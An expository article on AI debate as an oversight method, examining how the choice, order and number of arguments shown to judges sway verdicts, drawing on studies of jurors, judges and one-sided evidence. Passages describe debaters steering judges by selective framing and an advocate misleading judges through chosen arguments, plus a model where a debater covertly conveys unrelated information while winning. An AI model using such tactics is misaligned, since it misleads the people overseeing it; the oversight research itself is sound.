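# Does the choice of arguments shown to human judges decide the outcome of AI debates?

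## What a judge sees in an AI debate, and how to measure whether the selection matters

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, who could not have settled the question alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Most questions worth debating have more arguments on each side than a short debate can hold, so the judge sees only some of them, in one order and at one length. If a different selection would have changed the verdict, the reward goes to the system that selected its arguments well, which may not be the one with the right answer.

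### Why people need help

People can supervise much AI work unaided. They can demonstrate some tasks to the system. There are other tasks they can't do themselves but whose results they can judge, such as a robot doing a backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. For still other tasks, people can't tell a good result from a bad one because the work is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and much of the field use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

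In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is millions of lines of code, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people can hardly read it. Software confirmed the proof, but most questions have no software that can check the answer in the reader's place.

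Judging AI output is difficult even on ordinary problems. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Having an AI model explain the answer may not help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Explanations written by a language model made them faster but also more trusting, so they got worse at spotting wrong answers.

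### Debate, consultancy and recursive debate

In the zero-sum debate game that Irving and colleagues set out, both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner.

In their everyday example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side predicts that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

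Irving and colleagues deliberately leave out other facts here, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. They defend the omission by comparing debate to the board game Go. The best opening move in Go depends on the whole tree of possible games, yet a single game between two strong players is evidence about which moves are good. In the same way, one line of argument between two strong debaters would be evidence about the whole tree of arguments. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the paper, expresses the hope that debaters can do "the sifting for us". This depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one, and on both debaters playing well. If a debater overlooks the best reply, the resulting line of argument gives the judge very little evidence about the rest of the tree.

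Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate. One adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and nobody argues against it. In the holiday case, Alice would argue for Alaska with no opponent, and the judge would learn about expedited passports only by asking the right question and getting an honest answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings. They gave the consultant twice as much space as a debater, so that judges could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats. The arrangement is common outside the laboratory. A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. Some experiments use a milder form. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges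 Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the adviser defends its own answer, so it is never assigned one that contradicts it.

Recursive debate splits a claim into sub-claims and follows one of them down until a human can judge it directly. The holiday dispute follows this pattern. It moves from whether Bali is better than Alaska to whether the traveller can get there, then to the passport, and then to a processing time that anyone can look up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to the intended use. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. Their dispute narrows from a function to a single call to a library, and then to which version of that library the live system runs. The judge checks the version without reading the rest of the code.

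### Four ways in which selection can matter

A question's argument pool is all the arguments that anyone could make on it. The most obvious effect of selection comes from the arguments that the judge never sees. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and they had revealed, on average, 3.5% of it by the end of a debate. If the decisive passage was in the rest, the judge had to decide without seeing it.

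An order effect occurs when presenting the same arguments in a different order changes the verdict. Psychologists call it primacy if the first arguments benefit and recency if the last ones do. One debater usually has to speak first, but Michael and colleagues had both write their opening statements at the same time, partly to keep the first speaker from framing the whole debate.

The number and length of the arguments may also affect the verdict. A judge of the holiday debate may well choose Bali after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four, and each verdict is reasonable given what the judge has heard. The effects of number and length are hard to separate in practice because more arguments usually mean more text. If an experiment increases both at once, researchers can't tell which one changed the judge's decision.

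The last route is the branch of the argument that the debaters follow. Suppose Alice had objected to Bali because of February's rain instead of the passport. Bob's point about expedited service would have been irrelevant, and the judge would have weighed the weather instead. Each statement makes some replies relevant and others irrelevant, so one early choice can exclude many later arguments rather than a single one. The effect is strict under the 2018 rules, where a debater who abandons one line of argument and starts another has admitted defeat.

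### Ten arguments, of which the judge hears a few

Suppose a question has ten equally strong arguments, six for the right answer and four for the wrong one. A judge who hears all ten and sides with the majority will be right. If the judge instead hears only three, picked at random, the majority may favour the wrong answer. There are 120 ways to pick three arguments from ten. In 36 of them, two of the three arguments favour the wrong answer, and in another 4, all three do, so the judge is wrong in 40 of 120 cases, or a third of the time.

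| Arguments the judge hears | Errors if chance picks them | Errors if an advocate for the wrong answer picks them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 26% | 100% |
| 7 | 17% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

Showing the judge more arguments slowly reduces errors when the arguments are chosen at random. When an advocate for the wrong answer chooses them, showing more doesn't help until there is room for nearly all of them. With room for seven, the advocate shows all four arguments for the wrong answer and only three for the right one, and the judge still errs every time despite having heard most of the pool. This is the same situation as consultancy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer.

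If two advocates can each show three or four arguments, the count is tied. The wrong side has only four, so it falls behind only when each advocate can show five. Below that limit, something other than the count must decide the outcome, such as who spoke first or what the judge believed beforehand.

The example leaves out refutation, which the case for debate depends on, but refutation alone does not break the tie. If the correct side uses one of its three turns to refute an opposing argument, each side has two arguments left. The correct side leads only if judges penalize an exposed falsehood more than they credit an ordinary argument. Michael and colleagues interpret the original proposal as calling for such a penalty, the heaviest possible for an exposed lie. They left this penalty out of their own instructions to judges because honest debaters also make mistakes.

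### Accuracy and dependence on selection

A judge's accuracy is separate from how much the verdicts depend on the selection of arguments. Suppose a judge decides ninety questions, each with the six-to-four pool, after hearing three random arguments on each. About sixty verdicts will be right. If the judge hears a new random selection on every question, about sixty will be right again, but about forty verdicts will have changed. A second judge has opinions that no argument changes, and they are correct on sixty of the questions. Both judges score 67%, although the selection entirely determines the first judge's verdicts and has no effect on the second's.

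Taking the majority verdict across many debates on the same question raises the first judge's accuracy towards 100%, but it doesn't improve the second judge's accuracy.

The same distinction appears in work on AI judges. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) sets out formally how two judges with the same average verdict can differ in how much their verdicts vary from prompt to prompt. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) contains an example, in a study of AI models as graders that borrows from the way umpires rule on wargames. The method of adjudication and the software around the model had no joint effect on the average odds (0.0% of the variation), but together they clearly affected which submissions received a different ruling.

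Changing the selection can also affect the judge without changing the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order to disclose them. In their mathematical model, a debater can use these choices to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win.

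### Splitting the variation in verdicts

To measure dependence on selection, score each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and ask where the differences between verdicts come from. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for AI benchmarks that carries over with little change. They treat a score as a sum of effects from the test item, from the particular output that the model produced for it, and from the judge. For debates the sum becomes:

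verdict = overall average + question + debate + judge + remainder

The question effect reflects how some questions are harder than others, and the judge effect reflects how some judges are better than others. The debate effect is how far one debate differs from others on the same question. Each effect has a variance, *V*, and the measure of dependence on selection is the debate effect's share of the total variance. For both judges in the ninety-question example, the total is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. All of it comes from the debate effect for the first judge and from the question effect for the second.

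The debate's share is an imperfect measure of the effect of selection. Two debates on the same question also differ in wording and in the debaters' skill, which inflates the share. If a selection sways some judges one way and some the other, that effect is counted in the remainder instead, making the share too low.

The split also tells an experimenter what to repeat. With *n* questions, *m* debates on each, and *K* judges from a large population who each see every debate, the variance of the average score is

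*V*(question)/*n* + *V*(debate)/*nm* + *V*(judge)/*K* + *V*(remainder)/*nmK*

Adding judges shrinks the last two terms but not the debate term. If a hundred judges agree about one transcript, that shows the transcript is persuasive, but another debate on the same question might have persuaded them of the opposite. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows a similar problem in simulated AI ratings of language learners' writing. Agreement between repeated runs of a single set-up was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is full agreement, but a coefficient for how well one such rating would generalize to other prompts and models was only 0.74. Using five runs instead of one raised that coefficient to 0.78, while using four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

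To fully separate the variation due to questions, debates and judges, an experiment needs several debates on each question, several judges for each debate, and several debates for each judge. Debate experiments rarely have all three. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with 17 debates on each of four detective stories and several judges per debate. But each participant judged only one debate, so we can't separate the variation due to judges from the remaining variation.

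Michael and colleagues offer a rougher estimate of how much the question being debated affects the outcome. If the question largely determined the outcome, verdicts on the same question would vary much less than verdicts overall. In their human debates, the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within questions, so there is no sign that the question had much effect. The variation within questions could come from the debate, the judge or chance. The estimate is weak because there were only 1.45 debates per question on average.

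In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used 21 human judges, accuracy varied less from judge to judge and from question to question in debate than in consultancy. The extra variation between judges in consultancy came from cases where the adviser argued for the wrong answer, in which some judges did far better than others.

Splitting the variation in verdicts can detect differences between selections made in the same way, but not a bias they all share. In the ten-argument example, if an advocate for the wrong answer picks all three arguments the judge sees, every verdict is wrong. The verdicts don't vary, so the debate's share of the variation is zero, even though the selection decided every verdict. To detect such a bias, the experimenter has to compare different ways of selecting, keeping the question and the argument pool fixed and changing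 only what the judge sees or when.

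## The same trial evidence in a different order

Order is the easiest part of a selection to test by itself, and psychologists have tested it with court cases since at least the 1930s. In a trial, as in a debate, two sides argue for opposite conclusions before someone who didn't see what happened.

### A damages trial with a week's delay

In 1925 the psychologist F. H. Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion", under which the side people hear first has the advantage. Later experiments did not support it as a law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale explored the question in a 1957 book. In many studies the first speaker had the advantage, in others the last did, and in some neither did.

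In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell obtained all three results from the same material by changing only the timing. They took court transcripts from a suit for damages over a defective vaporizer and edited them into two long blocks, one with everything that supported the plaintiff and one with everything that supported the other side. They varied which block people heard first. They also varied whether a week passed between the blocks, or between the second block and the judgment. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, a textbook chapter, summarizes the results:

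| Delay between the two sides | Delay before the judgment | Side that gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The first |
| One week | None | The last |

Memory seems to explain the last side's advantage. People remembered much more of what they had just heard than of what they had heard a week before. Memory explains the first side's advantage less well, because both blocks were about a week old when people made their judgment. Miller and Campbell measured what people had retained, and it did not account for the change in their opinions.

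A shorter gap between the two sides can have a similar effect. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, found a primacy effect in simulated jurors, who convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first. But when Pennington put an overnight recess between the two sides, the side that went last had the advantage, according to Enescu and Kuhn (2012) in *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*.

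A judge who reads a debate in one sitting and rules immediately is most like the people in the table's top row, who showed no order effect. That is reassuring, but it is one result, and many later experiments found order effects even when people judged immediately.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992 shows how order could matter even to someone who forgets nothing. It describes a person who revises a belief after each new argument. The belief is a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and each argument has a strength between 0 and 1. The rule differs for the two sides:

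After an argument for: new belief = old belief + *β* × (1 − old belief) × strength

After an argument against: new belief = old belief − *α* × old belief × strength

The constant *α* is the person's sensitivity to arguments against the claim, and *β* is their sensitivity to arguments for it, where 1 is full sensitivity. An argument for the claim moves belief part of the way to certainty. An argument against it removes a fraction of the existing belief, so it lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues) describes this as the hypothesis that the same disconfirming information has more impact when the anchor, meaning the existing belief, is larger.

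Suppose a judge with full sensitivity starts with a belief of 0.5 in a claim and hears one argument on each side, both of strength 0.6. If the supporting argument comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The opposing argument then lowers it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.32. In the opposite order, belief falls to 0.2 and then rises by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.68. The judge therefore accepts the claim only when the opposing argument comes first.

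Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, a judge who starts at 0.5 and hears two equally strong opposing arguments ends at 0.5 in either order. An argument that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, and an equally strong opposing argument divides them by four. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the second argument moves the judge's belief past 0.5.

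The size of the overshoot has a simple form. With full sensitivity, let the starting belief be *b*, the strength of the argument for be *p* and the strength of the argument against be *q*. Then:

Against, then for: *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *p*

For, then against: *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *q*)

The difference is *pq*. The starting belief drops out, so order moves a convinced judge exactly as far as an undecided one. Whether the move changes the verdict is another matter:

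| Starting belief | Two arguments of strength 0.6: for first / against first | Two arguments of strength 0.2: for first / against first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.78 |

The last speaker wins regardless of the judge's initial belief if the arguments are strong. If they are weak, order changes the verdict only when that belief was between about 0.47 and 0.53.

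The model also implies that order makes no difference when all the evidence points the same way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors checking a company's accounts. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect with conflicting evidence, and a stronger one when the items were further apart in value, as the product *pq* would suggest. The effect remained despite training meant to help people understand the task.

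All of this assumes that people revise their belief after each argument. When people give a single judgment at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first item to carry more weight if the task is short and simple. If the task is complex, as a legal case is, they again expected recency, because combining everything at once is so demanding that people fall back on updating piece by piece.

### Jurors and judges

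Legal scholars were slow to agree on whether jurors give more weight to the evidence they hear first or last. Nine years after the vaporizer experiment, Lawson still predicted primacy in jurors "with a reasonably high degree of confidence" in a law review article quoted by Temple Law. Most of the newer experiments point to recency instead.

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) compared judging after each piece of evidence with judging only after each set of four. Its 159 participants read about a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for each side. Among those who judged piece by piece, the average estimated probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and the verdicts also shifted. Among those who judged set by set, order made no significant difference to the estimates or the verdicts, contrary to what Hogarth and Einhorn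 expected of a complex task.

Another result complicates this explanation. The researchers asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if not, then put the answers into Bayes' rule. Participants' piece-by-piece estimates of guilt did not differ significantly from what the rule gave. Bayes' rule can't produce an order effect if the strength of each piece is fixed, so the order may have changed how strong the evidence seemed rather than how participants combined it. Small deviations from the rule could also have added up over eight steps.

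*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) found a recency effect in mock jurors who gave their verdict only at the end. The jurors decided whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe. In the larger of two experiments, with 332 people, the share of guilty verdicts was roughly 25 percentage points higher when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first. With a mixed order, the share was in between. The smaller experiment tested only the mixed order and the order with incriminating evidence first. Order affected the estimated probability of guilt, but its direct effect on verdicts was not significant.

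Engel and colleagues also asked some participants halfway through which way they were leaning. Of those who had seen the incriminating half, about 60% leaned towards conviction, but only 33% convicted in the end. Of those who had seen the exonerating half, 12% leaned towards conviction, but 58% eventually convicted. Engel and colleagues interpret this reversal as people correcting for a one-sided start. The belief-adjustment model produces the same reversal without deliberate correction, because opposing evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

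The theft case also arguably had a correct answer. The authors calculated that the evidence made the employee's guilt more than 99.9% probable. If so, the order of the evidence affected how many people were right, although a juror who demands proof beyond reasonable doubt might fairly object to this kind of calculation.

The order of evidence can change how guilty a defendant seems without changing the verdict. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022), in *Law and order effects*, gave 407 law students a murder case with four pieces of evidence. Late evidence influenced the students' ratings of guilt more than early evidence did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people tend to hold on to their first belief. Conviction rates did not depend on order, as one would expect if few students were close to changing their verdict.

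Enescu and Kuhn sent a 20-minute film of a mock trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. The defendant was accused of injuring a motorcyclist. A forensic expert testified against him, a friend gave him an alibi, and a stranger who had seen the accident described a car of a different colour. Each judge saw these three witnesses in one of six orders. The judges convicted significantly less often when the stranger came last. This result needs some caution because only 208 judges replied, between 24 and 42 for each order, and nearly half of those who replied were lay judges.

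*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training that also found a strong recency effect. The study used six simplified real cases and collected 715 final ratings of guilt. Bessis and colleagues then gave the same cases to two OpenAI language models. Order affected the ratings of GPT-4o (2024) and, to a lesser degree, those of GPT-5.2 (late 2025). Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably remove the effect, so replacing a human judge with an AI model does not guarantee that order effects will disappear. Experiments have also looked for these effects in AI debates.

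Speaking last doesn't help with every kind of decision. The prosecutor gains by speaking first when the decision is how long a sentence should be, according to experiments by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack that Enescu and Kuhn review. The sentence the prosecutor asks for becomes the anchor, and the defence draws more attention to the prosecution's case by attacking it.

The last speaker in a debate can also answer what the other side has said, an advantage that has nothing to do with memory or anchors. A 1962 experiment by Insko, which Engel and colleagues summarize, varied whether each side's statement addressed the opposing evidence. Recency appeared when only the second statement did so, and primacy appeared when only the first did so and people knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. In both cases the side that addressed its opponent's evidence gained, so some of what looks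 like an effect of position in a real exchange may be an effect of rebuttal, which a judge has good reason to be moved by.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

People who evaluate arguments for a living ought to be the best at resisting an order effect, especially on a puzzle they already know. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used the trolley problem, a standard ethics puzzle in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can save them by switching the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can save them by pushing a person into its path.

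Participants rated how bad each act was on a seven-point scale. Of those who saw the switch first, 24% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. People judged the switch more harshly after they had condemned the push.

Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found in 2012 with a different sample and a wider range of moral puzzles. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or a stable opinion about it, were no less affected. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when the switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

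Asking participants to reflect didn't reduce the order effect either. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and then had to wait fifteen seconds, with the text still on the screen, before they could answer. They took about twice as long as the rest. However, the 2015 study did not replicate one result from 2012, when order had also changed whether philosophers endorsed a general principle about harming one person to save others. In 2012, 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%.

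We can learn more from these experiments about expertise than about which side of a debate would benefit. No one argued for a side, and the participants judged two separate cases, where the wish to be consistent can carry the first judgment over to the second. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports similar effects with pairs of civil and criminal cases, mostly among laypeople. A debate judge who rules on several related questions in a row could be affected in the same way. For a judge with a single question, the useful finding is that neither training nor pausing to think reliably protects against order effects.

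### A judge who can reread the transcript

The 2015 study of philosophers is the largest replication among these experiments, but it didn't use opposing arguments. Separate experiments have tested trial evidence, most with a few hundred people or fewer, and their results vary with the procedure. Engel and colleagues found the earlier results so mixed that they declined to predict a direction. Their own results and those of the other recent studies of jurors and judges tend to show that later evidence has more influence, with shifts of about 15 to 20 percentage points in the estimated probability of guilt where the effect is clear. An average of all these results would mean little, because the experiments differ in whether they included a week-long delay and whether they asked for running estimates or a single verdict.

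Many of the procedures also kept people from going back to earlier evidence. Engel and colleagues showed each piece of evidence once without letting people revisit it, and Enescu and Kuhn told their judges to watch the film only once. A debate judge normally has the whole transcript and can reread the opening statement before deciding. That should weaken any order effect caused by forgetting, including the recency effects that Miller and Campbell found after a week's gap and Pennington found after a night's.

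Rereading is less likely to help if the order has changed what the evidence seems to mean. Engel and colleagues had participants rate the same kinds of evidence before the case, in an everyday setting, and again after their verdict. The ratings moved towards the verdict each person had chosen by about 5% of the scale. This shift was small and no larger in one order than another, but it suggests that someone who returns to an early argument already has a conclusion in mind. Maegherman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charman and colleagues in which the first piece of evidence affected how people evaluated the next one, and the last piece had the greatest effect on their overall assessment of guilt.

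The direct test would be to let one group reread the evidence and prevent another from doing so, but none of these experiments did that. The nearest substitute is to compare judging piece by piece with judging a whole set. In a second experiment, Qiao and Lagnado had 93 people judge the first side's evidence piece by piece and the other side's all together. The average estimate of guilt was 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last. That difference was not statistically significant, but the reported statistics are compatible with anything from a 4-point advantage for the first side to a 15-point advantage for the last. They don't rule out an effect as large as the one Engel and colleagues found.

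The judgments a debate judge has to record may therefore matter as much as the material the judge can reread. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiments, recency was clearest when people entered a probability after every statement, and no order effect was detected when they read everything before giving one verdict. Asking a debate judge for a single provisional opinion is probably harmless, since it did not change the effect of order in Engel and colleagues' experiments.

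## People given half of the arguments, and what hearing the other side changes

Everyone in the experiments on order eventually saw the same evidence, but a short debate leaves some arguments out, and the judge may not notice that they are missing. Psychologists have studied the extreme case, in which people hear only one side, and what happens when they later hear the other.

### A school merger argued from one side

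Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was running out. The school could merge with another one, or stay where it was and hope for rain. Of these participants, 252 read the full article, which contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments.

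People who had read one side felt as well informed as people who had read both. The two groups' average ratings of whether the information was sufficient, relevant and trustworthy differed by 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of about 0.02 either way. People who had read one side felt equally competent to decide, were more confident in their recommendation (0.71 against 0.65), and expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them.

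The recommendations depended heavily on the article. 88% of people who read only the case for merging recommended merging, and 77% of those who read only the case for staying separate recommended staying separate, according to South Seattle Emerald's *When Do We Have Enough Information to Make a Decision?* (2024). Among those who read both, 55% recommended merging. Which article people read accounted for about 34% of the variation in their recommendations, which is the same kind of measure as the debate's share of the variation in verdicts.

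About half of the one-sided readers then read a second article with the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that people would stick to their first position, and most did. Of those who had started with the case for merging, 64% kept their recommendation, as did 68% of those who had started with the case for staying separate. But about a third switched, which was enough to erase the difference between the two groups. If nearly all of them switched to the side they had just read, support for merging fell from 88% to about 52% in the first group and rose from 23% to about 55% in the second. Support across both groups finished at 52%, close to the 55% among people who had read everything at once. Their confidence fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67.

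This is encouraging for debate, with some reservations. The school was fictional, so nobody had a prior opinion of it, and judges who already hold a belief may be harder to persuade. The question also had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that people's recommendations depended on which arguments were selected, but not that the selection led people to wrong answers. The second article contained every argument the first had left out, whereas a debater has room for only some of them.

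### Judging a lawsuit from one party's case

The readers in the school experiment who saw only one side had no particular reason to suspect that anything was missing. The judge in a consultancy, however, knows that the adviser is arguing for an assigned answer, so a sensible judge would take into account the arguments an opponent would have made.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people make enough allowance for having heard only one side. They wrote short versions of six real legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing after he refused to move his conversations with employees to a back room. He sued for false arrest, arguing that the store had allowed such conversations for three years and was trying to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract entitled it to make him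 move. Every participant read the background, which contained all the facts, so either side's arguments were fairly easy to guess.

Some students then read the plaintiff's arguments, some the defendant's and some both. They predicted how many of 20 other people, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly reminded the one-sided readers that those 20 people had seen more than they had. The predictions still leaned towards the side the students had read:

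| Arguments read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written cases | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

In the filmed version, actors playing lawyers argued two of the cases for nearly four minutes a side. The gap between the one-sided groups grew from about three votes with the written cases to about five with the films, but the films differed in length as well as delivery.

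One-sided readers were also overconfident. The researchers asked the students for a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number of votes. In the written cases, one-sided readers gave narrower ranges, averaging 10.4 votes compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. Yet their predictions were no more accurate, and were less accurate if they had read the plaintiff's case. One side's case is more coherent than two conflicting ones, and people seem to treat coherence as a sign of accuracy. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the judge has heard enough.

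The bias was largest when the two sides were evenly matched. Across the six written cases, the correlation between the size of the bias and the difference in the two sides' persuasiveness was −0.75. Six cases are too few for the exact figure to be reliable, but the pattern is worrying because judges most need help on close questions.

In a further experiment with two of the cases, the researchers asked half of the students to rate whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This narrowed the gap between students who read the plaintiff's arguments and students who read the defendant's to 2.7 votes, compared with 7.1 among those who weren't asked. On average, the students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so they had mostly failed to think about it rather than dismissed it.

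Brenner and colleagues asked students to predict other people's votes, and the students' own verdicts might have moved by a different amount. But the experiments show that people can know they were given a one-sided selection without correcting for it.

### What a judge should infer from arguments that an advocate chose

A small calculation shows how large the correction should be. Suppose the judge of the holiday debate considers two argument pools equally likely. One has six arguments for Bali and four for Alaska, and the other has the reverse. The judge hears three arguments, all for Bali.

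If the three arguments were picked at random, they are good evidence that the pool favours Bali. Of the 120 ways to pick three arguments from each pool, 20 give three Bali arguments in the first pool and only 4 do in the second. The odds that the pool favours Bali therefore rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. If Bali's advocate picked them, the judge would have heard three Bali arguments whichever pool was the real one, so the probability should stay at 50%. A judge who treats the advocate's choice as a random sample wrongly ends up at 83%.

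A judge can learn from what an advocate leaves out only if the advocate had room to include it. If Bali's advocate was allowed five arguments and made only four, the judge can conclude that there were no more, and that the pool favours Alaska. Under a tight limit, the judge can't tell an advocate who has four arguments from one who has six.

Economists call the failure to make this correction selection neglect. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured it in a setting without persuasion. Participants estimated a hidden number, the average of six random draws from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one draw and guessed whether the hidden number was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the other draws on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added draws from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions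 about it correctly before they could begin.

In one task, a participant who followed the first draw saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing draws had to be below 100, and the values below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Averaging only the visible draws gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group, the computer displayed a 70 for each missing draw, and the median answer was 110.

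Across all eight tasks, the selection moved people's estimates about halfway from the correct answer to the answer they would reach by ignoring the missing draws. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify a rule they followed, but 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing draws or did not correct at all. If debate judges are similar, a one-sided selection of arguments would strongly affect some judges on a panel and not affect others.

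The difficulty of correcting for missing draws does not explain most of the neglect. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of draws that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Many participants also ignored missing draws that the computer had hidden at random, though they only had to count each one as 100. Harder arithmetic with the visible numbers increased neglect even when every missing draw had to be a 70. People who are busy with the material in front of them seem to have less attention left for what is missing, which could also happen to a judge struggling to follow a technical argument.

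A hint to pay attention to the draws that the computer had not shown worked about as well as the rating question in the lawsuit experiment. It reduced average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3 and median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1, where 1 means ignoring the missing draws completely. Participants who had already received feedback on six similar tasks neglected the missing draws as much as everyone else. In an earlier version of the study, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people, but they mostly kept their own.

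An opponent in a debate can both remind the judge that an argument is missing and supply it, so debate could be more effective than a general warning. This works only if the opponent has noticed the omission and has room to mention it.

### When judges choose what to hear

In Enke's experiment, the computer selected information that agreed with the participant's first guess. When people choose for themselves, they also tend to pick information that supports what they already think, say or do. Psychologists call this selective exposure.

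In a typical experiment, people first make a decision, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. They then choose what to read from a list of article titles, half of which support their decision. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of this kind, with almost 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred supporting information by 0.36 standard deviations. By the researchers' formula for comparing studies, this corresponds to odds of 1.92 to 1. If 100 people each chose between one supporting and one opposing article, about 66 would choose the supporting one.

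The preference varied with the situation. The last column below applies the same formula to the average for each:

| Situation | Preference for agreeable information | People in 100 who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66 |
| The issue touches people's values | 0.51 | 72 |
| The issue does not | 0.24 | 61 |
| Agreeable information is more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73 |
| Opposing information is more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33 |

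The reversal in the last row is encouraging for debate, though it rests on only 11 of the 300 groups of participants. For example, people who expected to argue with an opponent tended to read the opponent's arguments because they needed to answer them. A judge whose task is to find the flaw in an argument might also look for objections to it. Having something at stake did not reverse the preference, which was about as strong when the issue affected people's own lives or rewards (0.39) as when it did not (0.35).

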